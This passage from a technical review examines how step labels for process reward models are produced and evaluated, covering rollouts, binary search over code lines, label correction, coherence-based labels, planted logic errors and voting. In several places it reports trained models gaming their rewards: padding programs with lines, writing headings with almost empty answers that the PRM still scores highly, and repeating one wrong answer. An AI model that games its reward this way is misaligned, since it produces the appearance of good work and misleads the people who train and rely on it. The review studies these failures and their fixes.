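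Both labels measure whether this particular model can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is correct. A model that writes 17 × 6 = 112 and then rechecks its arithmetic may well reach the right answer, and the false step then gets a positive label. A sound opening to a proof gets a negative label if the model can't finish the proof. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues of the Qwen team distinguish a PRM, which should judge the current step, from a value model, which predicts future success. Rollout labels are suited to training a value model.

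The labels also depend on the model that writes the completions. *SCAN* (2025) attributes the label noise mainly to that model's mistakes. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, use a language-model judge to detect self-correction, which inflates labels, and lower the affected labels. The PRM then revises doubtful labels during training, based on its own confidence. Their method raised average F1 by up to 27 points over PRMs trained on the noisy labels.

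### Finding the first unrecoverable line

Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) give the clearest early example for code in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*. They had about 30,000 programming problems with unit tests, which run a program on set inputs and compare its output with the expected one. They treated each line of code as a step and labelled it "correct" if at least one of $K=20$ completions of the program up to and including that line passed every test.

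Testing every line this way would be slow, so they use binary search. The search first tests the program up to its middle line. If any of the 20 completions passes, it moves to the second half, and if all of them fail, it moves to the first half. It keeps halving the range until it finds the shortest opening that the model could not complete. The last line of that opening and all later lines are labelled −1, and the earlier lines are labelled +1.

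For a 40-line program, the search tests at most 6 openings instead of 40, so it needs at most 120 completions instead of 800. The programs in this study averaged about 17 lines, so the typical saving was smaller: the search needed at most 100 completions instead of 340. Sampling also stops as soon as one completion passes.

Binary search works only if the labels switch from correct to incorrect once and never switch back. In principle they do, because anyone who can complete the first 30 lines into a working program can also complete the first 20, by writing the next ten lines and then the same completion. But with only 20 samples, the model may never write those ten lines.

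The PRM learns to predict the labels by minimising squared error, which worked better than cross-entropy in the group's trials:

$$\min_\phi \sum \big(R_\phi(x,y^{\le m})-l_m\big)^2 .$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y^{\le m}$ the program up to line $m$, $l_m$ the label and $R_\phi$ the PRM's score.

Dai and colleagues wanted the PRM for reinforcement learning, not for choosing among finished programs. In ordinary training from unit tests, a program gets a reward of 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise, so a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. The PRM adds a "dense" reward at the end of each line. This reward has a weight of 0.25 for programs that fail the tests and 0.025 for those that pass, since working programs need little extra guidance.

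The model being trained can exploit these rewards by writing more lines. To prevent this, Dai and colleagues divide each line's reward by the number of lines. They also give comments a label of 0, because comments are easier to write than correct code.

The PRM also serves as the starting point for the value function in PPO, a standard training algorithm. The value function predicts how much reward an unfinished output will eventually earn. A rollout label estimates almost the same quantity, so it doesn't matter here that the label is a weak measure of correctness.

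The table shows the percentage of problems solved. HumanEval and MBPP contain short Python tasks, and LiveCodeBench contains competition problems with their publication dates. Doubao-Lite is an in-house ByteDance model about the same size as Qwen2.5-7B.

| Model and use of the PRM | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no PRM | 73.8 | 62.4 | 27.5 |
| Value function only | 75.4 | 63.1 | 29.6 |
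| Dense reward only | 76.0 | 63.4 | 28.5 |
| Both | 74.3 | 65.4 | 30.1 |
| Doubao-Lite, no PRM | 65.1 | 61.9 | 28.2 |
| Value function only | 69.8 | 63.3 | 28.2 |
| Dense reward only | 70.0 | 62.1 | 28.9 |
| Both | 70.9 | 63.8 | 29.8 |

Combining both uses raised LiveCodeBench scores by 2.6 and 1.6 points, or about 16 and 10 problems out of 612. The results have no error bars, so it is uncertain which use helped more on its own. The value function alone gave most of the LiveCodeBench gain for Qwen but none of it for Doubao-Lite. The PRM helped with responses longer than 100 tokens and made no difference or did slight harm on shorter ones.

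The choice of training data mattered more than these averages suggest. When the PRM was trained on all 838,000 labelled programs, Doubao-Lite scored 26.9% on LiveCodeBench, below the 28.2% it scored without a PRM. The 29.8% in the table came from training the PRM on a subset of 352,000 programs that failed at first but had a recoverable opening. Those programs contain both kinds of label, so the PRM has to learn where they went wrong. If every attempt at a problem passes or every attempt fails, the PRM can memorise whether the problem is easy.

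These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Vibe Coding*, a review published in August 2026, reports that leading models score 95% or more on both HumanEval and MBPP.

### Unlucky failures and lucky guesses

Suppose that the model can complete a certain opening successfully 10% of the time. The opening is recoverable, but all 20 attempts may still fail. The chance of at least one success is

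$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88,$$

so the label will be wrong about 12% of the time.

Binary search makes this worse, because one unlucky failure sends the search in the wrong direction. In a 17-line program whose only fatal error is on the last line, the search tests the first 9, 13, 15 and 16 lines before it reaches the end. If 10% of attempts to finish from each of these openings succeed, all four tests pass with a probability of only $0.88^4$, or about 60%. If the test at line 9 fails by bad luck, at least eight good lines will get the label −1.

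An example in the paper's appendix looks like such a case. The task is to find the shortest string that does not occur in any of a list of passwords. The generated program defines a helper function that checks whether one string contains another, then starts a second function to find the answer. Binary search marks everything from the second function's opening line onwards as wrong, although that line only names the function. The first real bug comes a little later, where the program calls the helper with its two arguments in the wrong order. The PRM, which was not trained on this program, gave the opening line +0.87 and the line with the bug −0.69, so it located the error better than the procedure that produced its training labels. Random label errors can average out over a large dataset, but a single example can't show how often they do.

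Lucky guesses can also produce false positives, particularly on multiple-choice questions. With ten options, the chance that at least one of eight blind guesses is right is $1-0.9^8$, or 57%. With four options, it is 90%. In the football case, a completion that never mentions acting in concert can still choose option G, which would be enough to mark the faulty steps before it as correct. Requiring two successes out of eight would cut the false-positive rate from guessing on ten options to 19%, but it would also reject more sound steps that the model has difficulty completing.

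Rollouts suit programming better than multiple-choice law partly because unit tests are much harder to pass by guessing. A program that printed yes or no at random on each of 20 tests would pass them all about once in a million attempts.

The labels can only be as good as the tests. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of reasoning in code generation, describes a program for a task about perfect squares that passes the basic tests but fails a more thorough set because it overlooks negative numbers. A faulty test can also reject a correct program, and rollouts can then mark every line of it as wrong. *Vibe Coding* cites an audit of benchmark problems that a model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, in which 59.4% of the audited problems had material defects in the tests or the problem description.

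### The same solutions with different labels

The best comparison of rollouts with other sources of labels is in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues collected 860,000 solutions and labelled them twice, once using eight rollouts per step and once using a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to judge each step. They also trained PRMs on the human labels of PRM800K and on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels.

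| Source of labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Model judge (same solutions) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The two middle rows are the most informative because they differ only in their labels. Switching from rollouts to a judge raised the F1 score for finding errors by 6.4 points. The gain came from harder problems. On olympiad problems, the judge-trained PRM scored 39.4 and the rollout-trained one 19.4, but on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the rollout-trained PRM did better, at 74.0 against 60.9. This fits the explanation that rollouts fail where the completing model is weak. The PRM trained on human labels did best overall with the least data, although its problems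 all came from one benchmark, MATH.

The Math-Shepherd PRM comes last in both columns, but the other three rank in the opposite order on best-of-8 accuracy. None of the four beats majority voting, which scored 66.2%. One reason is that best-of-N checks only the final answer. The researchers manually checked solutions with correct answers and found many with faulty steps, especially on hard problems. A PRM that correctly gives such a solution a low score may have lower best-of-N accuracy as a result.

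PRMs trained on rollout labels rarely mark down wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer. ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions. A Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error in an average of 3.8% of them, compared with 38.2% for the same model trained on PRM800K. Rollout labelling makes such misses likely, because a wrong step that led to the right answer once will often do so again and be labelled correct.

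Step scores from PRMs trained on rollout labels also need to be combined differently. If each score estimates the chance of eventual success, the last one already reflects the whole solution. Zhang and colleagues found that using the last score worked best for rollout-trained PRMs, while the minimum or the product worked better for PRMs trained on judge or human labels. However, using only the last score makes a PRM work much like an outcome reward model. The earlier comparison across 14 fields used the minimum for Math-Shepherd too, so it may understate that model's performance.

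The Qwen team's remedy was consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agree on where the first error is. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions survived. A PRM trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on the whole set with the judge's labels, and clearly better than one trained on the whole set with rollout labels. So at this scale filtering reduced the training data needed but did not improve on the judge's labels. The final 7B model, built with the same method, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.2 for the judge. A student model can evidently do better than its labeller when a second, independent source of labels is used to filter out some of the labeller's mistakes.

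Soft and hard labels performed about equally well on 3 million unfiltered examples, but hard labels were clearly better on the 1.5 million that remained after filtering. The best rule for hard labels was the most lenient, which accepts a step if any of the eight completions succeeds. That result comes from mathematics problems, where lucky guesses are rarer than in multiple-choice tests, so it may not hold for law or medicine.

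### Lines, plans or functions

Programs don't divide into natural steps the way mathematical solutions usually do. A program is easy to split into lines, but a long one can have hundreds, and many lines, like the one that names the function in the password example, are neither right nor wrong by themselves.

*Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) also works with small pieces of code but avoids rollouts. It changes or rewrites individual statements, then compiles and runs the program to see whether it still works. Only one statement has changed, so the cause of a failure is clear. But like VersaPRM's artificial errors, the altered statements may not resemble the mistakes that models make.

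Another option is to judge the reasoning that comes before the code. CodePRM treats a written plan as the steps and gives the reward model the results of running the code. This requires a finished program, so CodePRM can't score a partial one. Fan and colleagues score the written reasoning as a whole. They trained a reward model on pairs of explanations in which a language model had either improved one or inserted subtle flaws into the other. On 219 manually checked pairs, the model preferred the better explanation 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, scored 66.9%, which suggests that judging the reasoning behind code is difficult even for strong models.

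As steps, functions are a compromise between lines and whole programs. *DreamPRM-Code* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2025, University of California, San Diego) prompts the generator to write the main function first and the helper functions after it. Each function begins with a short description of what it does. In one example, the main function chooses Dijkstra's algorithm, a method for finding shortest paths, and the next two functions implement the search and build the graph. The first step therefore shows the overall plan, which a PRM can judge before the details are written.

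The group, Zhang, Qin and colleagues, extended the method in *FunPRM* (early 2026). They found that harder problems generally led to more functions, but that some hard problems needed only one. In those cases the PRM gives a single score, like an outcome reward model.

### Using finished programs to correct the labels

Both San Diego papers start with rollout labels for partial programs and then try to correct them using unit tests, which give nearly perfect labels for finished programs. The procedure is a form of meta-learning in which the rollout labels change during training.

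It repeats two steps. First, the PRM takes one training step on the partial programs $s_i$ with their current labels $y_i$. With a squared-error loss and learning rate $\eta$, its parameters change from $\phi$ to

$$\phi'=\phi-\eta\,\nabla_\phi\sum_i\big(f_\phi(s_i)-y_i\big)^2 .$$

The updated PRM then predicts which finished programs pass their tests, with a loss $L_{\text{final}}$. The effect of each label on that loss is

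$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{final}}(\phi')}{\partial y_i}=2\eta\,\nabla_\phi f_\phi(s_i)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{final}}(\phi').$$

FunPRM raises a partial program's label if giving that program a higher score would also improve the PRM's predictions for finished programs, and lowers the label if the higher score would make those predictions worse. It uses two extra gradient calculations to approximate the derivative that determines this change. It stores one adjustable correction for each label and keeps the corrected label between 0 and 1. A neural network could predict the corrections instead, but it would probably overfit because coding datasets are small.

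This procedure makes the step labels better at predicting final results, which doesn't necessarily make them better at locating errors. Neither paper compares the corrected labels with human judgments.

DreamPRM-Code and FunPRM are both trained on 601 LiveCodeBench problems published before August 2024. In the main test, they choose among programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini for 131 problems published after February 2025. DreamPRM-Code has 3 billion parameters, outputs a score directly and chooses among four programs per problem. FunPRM has 7 billion parameters, is generative and chooses among eight. Both score a program by averaging its step scores.

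| Method | Solved (%) | Problems out of 131 |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, one program | 77.1 | 101 |
| Outcome reward model | 79.4 | 104 |
| FunPRM without function steps | 80.1 | 105 |
| FunPRM without label correction | 80.2 | 105 |
| FunPRM | 80.9 | 106 |

FunPRM solves exactly one fewer problem when either the function steps or the label correction is removed, so this test can't show that either helps. DreamPRM-Code has the same scores as FunPRM with label correction, without it, and for the outcome-model baseline, even when the results are split by difficulty. With so few problems, that could be a coincidence, or the later paper may have reused some results. Either way, the two papers should not count as independent confirmations.

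FunPRM's larger test is better evidence. It has 454 LiveCodeBench problems and four weaker generators, again with eight programs per problem.

| Generator | One program (%) | Outcome reward model (%) | Skywork-PRM (%) | FunPRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 33.12 | 35.44 | 33.92 | 36.34 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.50 | 28.40 | 29.30 | 29.74 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 18.00 | 18.67 | 19.40 | 21.37 |
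| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 16.87 | 18.03 | 18.72 | 19.60 |

FunPRM beats the outcome reward model by 0.9 to 2.7 points, or about 4 to 12 problems. It also leads by 0.7 to 4.2 points with all four generators on 340 problems from BigCodeBench, which tests the use of software libraries. Such consistent results are unlikely to be pure luck, but their cause is less certain. Asking for separate, documented functions may improve the code before any PRM scores it, and the comparison has no results for the generators with that prompt alone. The outcome reward model is also discriminative while FunPRM is generative, so the type of model could explain part of the difference.

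Both papers describe 80.9% on LiveCodeBench as state of the art, but they compared it with models from 2025 such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5. On BigCodeBench, FunPRM's best result was 47.9%, whereas *Vibe Coding* reports scores of around 60% for leading models in August 2026. This work does not test whether a small PRM would still help a current model choose among its programs.

*Reasoning Through Execution* (2024) questions whether code needs a trained PRM at all. In its experiments, running finished programs and having an existing language model reason about the results worked better than scoring individual lines. This is a strong argument against training a PRM when tests are available. FunPRM is meant for cases where they aren't, since it chooses among programs without using test results.

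### A PRM for writing tests

*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) applies rollouts to the related task of writing the tests. Given a programming problem and a faulty program, the model must find an input on which the program fails and predict the correct output. A computer can check both parts by running the faulty program and a correct one.

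The steps are written reasoning, not code, in which the model analyses the bug, designs a test and works out the expected output. After each step, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B writes eight completions. A step is labelled correct if the success rate after it is at least 0.9 times the rate before it. For the first step, or when the previous rate was zero, the success rate must be at least 0.5. Suppose eight of eight completions succeed before a step and only one of eight after it. The any-success rule would accept the step, but this rule rejects it because it made success much less likely.

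However, the rule is sensitive to chance. With eight completions, a ratio of 0.9 means that the number of successes must not fall at all. If a harmless step leaves the true success rate at 50%, the measured number will still fall about 40% of the time because the two sets of completions differ. The step will then count as wrong.

To remove such errors, Gan and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to judge every step and kept only the solutions where it agreed with the rollouts on all of them. This left 69,400 of the 165,700 labels (42%), close to the 40% that the Qwen team kept in mathematics.

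The group then checked 450 step labels by hand, from 150 examples kept out of training, and corrected 46. About 90% of the labels were therefore right, though people reviewing an existing label may be more inclined to accept it than people labelling from scratch. The trained PRM agreed with the corrected labels on 77.1% of steps. Its published precision and recall imply that about 57% of the steps were correct, so a model that approved every step would have agreed on about 57%. Few other studies of PRMs for code have checked the step scores directly.

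When the PRM's scores were used as a reward for training a 7B model, they helped only if they were limited to attempts that had already succeeded. Without the PRM, the model produced a successful test for 25.17% of the evaluation tasks. Adding the PRM's scores to every attempt lowered this to 23.34%. The model had learned to keep the required headings and write almost nothing under them, and the PRM, which had not been trained on such empty answers, could still give them high scores. Adding the scores only to successful attempts raised the result to 27.69%. Fan and colleagues use the same condition in *ReCode*, and the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) similarly advises developers to keep process rewards tied to the final tests.

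This condition removes much of the benefit that Dai and colleagues wanted from a PRM in 2024. They gave its scores ten times more weight on failed programs, because the model learned nothing from unit tests in those cases. Under the newer rule, the PRM only helps the model distinguish better from worse reasoning among attempts that already work.

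## Changing what a step label asserts

A rollout label records whether a model can still finish a solution, and a judge's label records whether a step is correct. *ContextPRM* (ICLR 2026) instead labels each step by whether it follows from the previous one, a judgment it treats as largely the same in every field. The paper reuses VersaPRM's questions and solutions, so any gain over VersaPRM must come from something other than domain coverage.

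### Judging a step against the one before it

The labeller grades each step as good, okay or bad, much as in VersaPRM. A step is bad if it has at least one of these flaws:

- Incorrect: it contains a factual or calculation error.
- Misinterpretation: it misunderstands the question's premise or goal.
- Logical fallacy: it contradicts something or draws a conclusion that does not follow.
- Misdirection: it brings in irrelevant information or reasoning.

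Only the fallacies are purely a matter of logic, since a false statement is bad under these rules even if it follows from the previous step. The older labels also covered coherence, because Zeng and colleagues define a step's reward as reflecting both its correctness and whether it follows from previous steps. The two sets of instructions therefore differ mainly in emphasis.

The input changes more. An ordinary PRM reads the question and every step so far, while ContextPRM reads only the question, the previous step and the current step. For a question $Q$ and steps $S_1,\dots,S_k$, the ordinary input for step $i$ is

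$$T_i=Q\oplus S_1\oplus\cdots\oplus S_i,$$

where $\oplus$ joins pieces of text. ContextPRM replaces it with

$$\tilde T_i=Q\oplus \mathcal F(S_{i-1},S_i).$$

The function $\mathcal F$ adds special markers that show where the context ends and the current step begins. The first step has no predecessor, so the question takes the predecessor's place.

A solution with $k$ steps becomes $k$ separate training examples. Training uses the usual loss for a discriminative PRM, summed over these examples, so the new parts are the model's input and the labels. The paper argues that a long input makes it hard for a PRM to find the earlier text that matters for the current step. But with the short input, the model cannot detect, for example, that step 6 contradicts step 2.

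Most schemes label every step after the first bad one as incorrect. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) criticises this rule for long solutions in which a model detects its mistake and recovers. It uses a language model to separate steps that carry an error forward from steps that end it. The paper used 1.7 million examples labelled this way to train a 7B PRM, but only for mathematics.

### Relabelling VersaPRM's solutions

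The new labeller was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It went through all 84,098 of VersaPRM's solutions, with these results:

| Original label | Solutions | Same result | Earlier first error | Later first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 36,935 | 27,823 | 9,112 | – |
| At least one error | 47,163 | 18,931 | 26,904 | 1,328 |
| Total | 84,098 | 46,754 | 36,016 | 1,328 |

The "earlier" column, which includes solutions that used to count as fully correct, covers 42.8% of the data. *ContextPRM* presents this as evidence that the new labels are more precise.

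The new labels are certainly stricter, but the paper reports no human check of them, and comparison with the older labels gives some reason to doubt their accuracy. On faulty solutions, the two labellers agree on the position of the first error only 40% of the time. Zeng and colleagues had checked a sample of such solutions and found the original label right in 70% of them. If that rate holds for the whole set, the new labeller disagrees with a correct original label in at least 30% of the faulty solutions. Some of these disagreements may follow from the new definition, as with the true but unhelpful opening sentence about early-successional plants, and others may be mistakes by gpt-4o-mini.

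### New labels, new input, or both

ContextPRM and VersaPRM both start from an 8B Llama model already trained on PRM800K. Across the nine fields that are neither mathematics nor math-adjacent, weighted majority voting beat ordinary majority voting by 6.5 points with ContextPRM and by 2.2 points with VersaPRM. These fields have 1,309 questions, so the gains are about 85 and 29 questions. Over all 14 fields, ContextPRM gained 5.4 points, which implies an average gain of about 3.5 points in mathematics and the math-adjacent fields.

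Under best-of-N, ContextPRM's gain in the nine distant fields was 6.3 points, almost as large as under weighted voting. Best-of-N relies entirely on the scores, so the scores carry information about which solutions are right.

To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers trained two more PRMs, each with only one of the changes. This table gives the differences from VersaPRM in percentage points.

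| New labels | New input | Nine distant fields | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | +0.84 | about 0 |
| No | Yes | +1.07 | +0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | +4.3 | −2.2 |

Together the two changes add 4.3 points, although their separate gains sum to only 1.9. (Another passage in the paper gives each separate gain as about 0.5 points.) The 2.2-point loss in mathematics is about three questions out of 150 and could easily be chance, though the paper calls it a trade-off for generality. The extra gain from combining the changes is about 31 questions, which is less likely to be chance, but the paper reports no error bars or repeated training runs.

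The comparison with VersaPRM also has two confounders. ContextPRM used gpt-4o-mini as the labeller instead of a 70B Llama model, and it trained for a different number of epochs (passes over the training data), three. The ablation limits how much either change could matter alone, because the PRM with only the new labels also trained on gpt-4o-mini labels for three epochs and gained less than a point.

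But the ablation cannot separate the effects of the new criteria and the new labeller, because the two always changed together. Perhaps any labels from gpt-4o-mini would have worked well with the shorter input. One way to test this would be to have gpt-4o-mini label the steps using VersaPRM's original instructions, then train on those labels with the new input format.

### Logic or knowledge

The paper explains its gains by "domain-agnostic logical flow". This fits its finding that a PRM trained on a single field can help in several others. The published examples fit less well. These are the scores for the solution about the vitamin needed for the beta-oxidation of fatty acids:

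| Step | ContextPRM | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|
| Describes beta-oxidation accurately | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Calls biotin a crucial cofactor | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Concludes that biotin is essential | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answers "biotin" | 0.34 | 1.00 |

With minimum aggregation, ContextPRM gives this wrong solution almost no weight, while VersaPRM gives it nearly full weight. But logic alone cannot show that the claim in the second step is false, so ContextPRM must use some knowledge of vitamins to score that step 0.01.

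ContextPRM gives the third step, "Therefore, biotin is essential", a score of 1.00, which is right for a judge of coherence because the step does follow from the false claim. The labelling rule, however, would have marked that step as incorrect because it comes after an error. Scores also rise again after an error in several other examples. Perhaps training left out the steps after the first error, as VersaPRM's did.

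The paper prints eight solutions in which ContextPRM catches an error that VersaPRM misses. Six of the errors are wrong facts, such as what biotin does, how fast certain plants reproduce or what Shapiro wrote about drug use. Another is an opening statement about plant communities that is true but irrelevant. In the last, the solution to a question about gerrymandering picks an option without considering the others. None of the eight is a clear case of a conclusion that does not follow from the previous step.

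ContextPRM's failures also suggest that knowledge of the subject explains some of its successes. In one failure, a solution lists the levels of a scale for patients recovering from brain injury and gives level 3 the description that belongs to level 4. ContextPRM scores that step at 0.99, which the paper attributes to a lack of precise knowledge of the scale. The paper gives a similar explanation for failures on legal doctrine and on methods of rating employees.

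The football case is also on the list of failures, but ContextPRM does better on it than the paper acknowledges. Its scores for the four steps are 1.00, 0.98, 0.49 and 0.11. The paper places the error at the second step, but the score first drops sharply at the third, which is arguably the real legal mistake. The lowest score, 0.11, also gives the solution little weight in a vote.

According to an online summary of the conference version, *ContextPRM* also sorts errors by type and finds that its gain in a field rises with the share of logical errors there, with a correlation of 0.80. This is some evidence for the logical explanation, but the figure needs some caution because the summary wrongly describes the training data as purely mathematical, and its category of logical errors includes misreadings of the question.

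Ordinary reward models may also depend less on isolated facts than the paper assumes. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that removing the question from the input barely changes the scores of leading reward models, and concluded that these models mainly reward a consistent structure. A PRM that rewarded coherence alone would make this problem worse, because a wrong solution can be very coherent.

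A more modest explanation fits the examples better. ContextPRM and VersaPRM come from the same 8B model, so they start with much the same knowledge. The short input puts one claim next to the question, which may help the model apply its knowledge of that claim. The new labels more often mark an early false claim instead of a later step. This could also explain why the two changes work so much better together, though nobody has tested it.

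### Planting errors in formal arguments

Step labels can also come from deliberately inserted errors, but those in VersaPRM made little difference, perhaps because a language model simply invented them. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) inserts errors into formal logic, where software can check both the mistake and its consequences.

To build a correct argument, a program works backwards from a conclusion to find facts and rules that lead to it, and a prover (software that checks formal inferences) confirms each step. The program then replaces one step with an error that suits the rule used there. Suppose the rule says that exactly one of Ann and Ben attended a meeting, and Ann attended. The correct conclusion is that Ben did not. The program might plant an error by treating "exactly one" as "at least one" and concluding that Ben attended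 too.

The prover then recalculates all the later steps as though Ben had attended. The resulting solution is sound up to a known point, makes a mistake there, and then reasons consistently from that mistake. The biotin solution goes wrong in the same way. The prover must also check that the false conclusion cannot be derived from the original earlier steps. If the conclusion can be derived from them, the program discards the example.

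Some of the planted errors are structural, such as using a rule backwards or relying on a fact before establishing it. In these cases the conclusion may be true, so the program checks the form of the argument instead. In one example, about a baker named Monkey Buns, the faulty version skips the step showing that he makes animal-shaped pastries but uses a rule that depends on it. Its final conclusion, that he never took over the family bakery, is still correct. Outcome labeling would mark this solution as good, and rollouts probably would too.

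Finally, a language model turns each correct argument and its faulty version into English, using the same names and background story for both. Its instructions ban words such as "wrong", "unsupported" and "assumes", which could give away the label. The training set has 20,000 examples with 11 types of error. Three confusions among "and", "or" and "exactly one" account for 54% of the examples. The PRM learns to reject the planted error and every step after it.

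Chi and Wang tested the PRMs with best-of-8 on seven logical reasoning benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Each generator is also the base model for the PRM that scores its solutions.

| Method of choosing | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model as scorer | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Best alternative PRM in the study | 57.5 | 61.0 |
| PRM trained on planted errors | 59.1 | 61.5 |
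| Majority voting, as published | 57.4 | 54.0 |

The training improves the base models as scorers by 6.3 and 4.8 points, but the margins over other PRMs are small. For Qwen, the strongest of these is a model adapted to mathematics.

The Llama result for majority voting is unreliable. The seven published scores average 60.9%, not the reported 57.4%, which would put majority voting ahead of the new PRM. One of the scores is also impossibly high, since it exceeds the published share of questions for which any of the eight solutions was right. The Qwen figures are consistent and show the PRM beating majority voting by 7.5 points.

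On one of the seven benchmarks, a version of MMLU-Pro without the mathematics, the new PRMs beat majority voting by 11.4 points with Llama and 5.4 with Qwen. The training data contain invented people and abstract rules, with no law, history or medicine, so these gains are better evidence for transferable logic than ContextPRM's examples. They are not conclusive, because the Llama base model already beat majority voting by 2.8 points before the training, and the training may also teach a model to use its existing knowledge to score steps.

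Transfer to mathematics was weak. On ProcessBench, the Llama model's average F1 rose from 4.1 without this training to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with 20,000, still far below the 56.5 of the Qwen model trained on PRM800K. Another Llama model, trained on medical steps, reached 25.2, so training on formal logic prepared a model for mathematics no better than training on medicine did. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may miss many errors in open-ended reasoning, and that the method suits fields whose arguments have an explicit logical form.

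They also gave 100 of their synthetic arguments to larger models. GPT-4o found the first unsupported step only 16% of the time, compared with 57.5% for GPT-5 and 82.5% for Gemini 3.1. ContextPRM uses the smaller version of GPT-4o to label steps. Ordinary exam solutions contain fewer tangled rules than these arguments, but the result is another reason to have people check the new labels.

### Measuring how a step changes the answer

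A label can also measure how much a step changes a model's belief about the answer. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, compare the probability of the right answer $A$ with and without step $s_i$, and do the same for $M$ wrong answers $\tilde A_m$:

$$r_i=\log\frac{p(A\mid q,s_i)}{p(A\mid q)}-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde A_m\mid q,s_i)}{p(\tilde A_m\mid q)} .$$

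Here $q$ is the question, and there are usually four wrong answers. If a step doubles the probability of the right answer and halves that of each wrong one, its reward is $\log 2+\log 2\approx 1.39$. A redundant step barely changes these probabilities, so its reward is near zero.

Because the model only has to read the candidate answers instead of writing completions, labelling took 84% less time and generated 98% less text than with rollouts. The resulting PRM scored 58.8 on PRMBench, a test of error detection, while a PRM trained on rollout labels scored 38.8.

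Like rollouts, the method measures whether a step leads towards the answer. A step that simply states the right answer would probably get a higher reward than a careful argument for it. Multiple-choice questions in law or medicine would supply the wrong answers without extra work, but the experiments cover only mathematics. The method also needs a reference answer, which many practical tasks outside mathematics lack, such as giving legal advice or writing philosophical essays.

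### Voting in place of a reference answer

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reference answer with repeated checking. A 14B Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then checked each solution 16 times without seeing the right answer. Each step's label is the majority verdict from these checks. The procedure then picks one written check that agrees with the majority on every step and uses it to train a generative PRM.

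The next table gives the F1 scores on ProcessBench for two versions of the PRM, one that generates only verdicts and one that generates an explanation before each verdict.

| Source of training labels | Verdicts only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One check, no reference answer | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Check with the reference answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| 16 checks, vote on the whole solution | 66.6 | 65.0 |
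| 16 checks, vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Voting on each step slightly outperforms using the reference answer. Rahman and colleagues argue that the reference answer biases the labeller, which then accepts bad steps in solutions that end correctly and rejects good steps in solutions that end incorrectly. The same concern applies to VersaPRM's labels.

However, the experiment does not establish that explanation. The voting method used 16 checks per solution, while the reference-answer method seems to have used one. Including the reference answer improved a single check by 2.5 points, so including it in all 16 might have done better still, but the comparison did not test that combination.

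The researchers also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the automatic labels. The voted labels agreed with theirs on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. The researchers did not report how often labels made with the reference answer agreed with their own, which would have tested their explanation directly.

If the 16 checks were independent and each was right 76% of the time, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The actual figure is 89%, probably because the checks share some errors, though mistakes in the human labels could account for part of the gap. Shared errors also limit voting outside mathematics. If a labeller has wrongly learned that biotin is needed for beta-oxidation, most of its 16 checks will probably repeat the mistake, and the majority vote will then be wrong too.

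However, the gains do not require a stronger labeller. When the labeller was a 14B model, the same size as the PRM, voting still raised the score from 61.8 to 65.1. This experiment avoids a problem with VersaPRM's results, which don't show how much of the gain came from its 70B labeller.

The PRM also worked as a reward for training a 7B mathematics model. When the explaining version supplied the only reward, the model averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from checking final answers. Rewarding agreement among the model's own 16 answers failed after 150 training steps because the model learned to repeat the same wrong answer. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they tested none of this outside mathematics.

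### Training without any labels

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, do without written checks as well. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and read off how likely a language model finds those signs. To test whether the first error is at step $j$, they put a plus after every earlier step and a minus after step $j$. The score of that position is

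$$\mathcal S(j)=\log p_j^-+\sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+,$$

where $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the model's probabilities for the two signs after step $t$. For a solution without errors, every sign is a plus and the first term disappears.

Suppose the model assigns the plus label probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 after the three steps of a solution. The probability that the first error is at step 2 is $0.9\times0.7=0.63$, and the probability of no error is $0.9\times0.3\times0.8\approx0.22$, so the best guess is that the first error is at step 2.

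The method improves on this by scoring about 13 solutions in one long text, so that the signs on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. A PRM built on the same language model proposes an error position for each solution, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the whole set of proposals looks plausible. An extra term in the objective keeps the PRM from converging too early.

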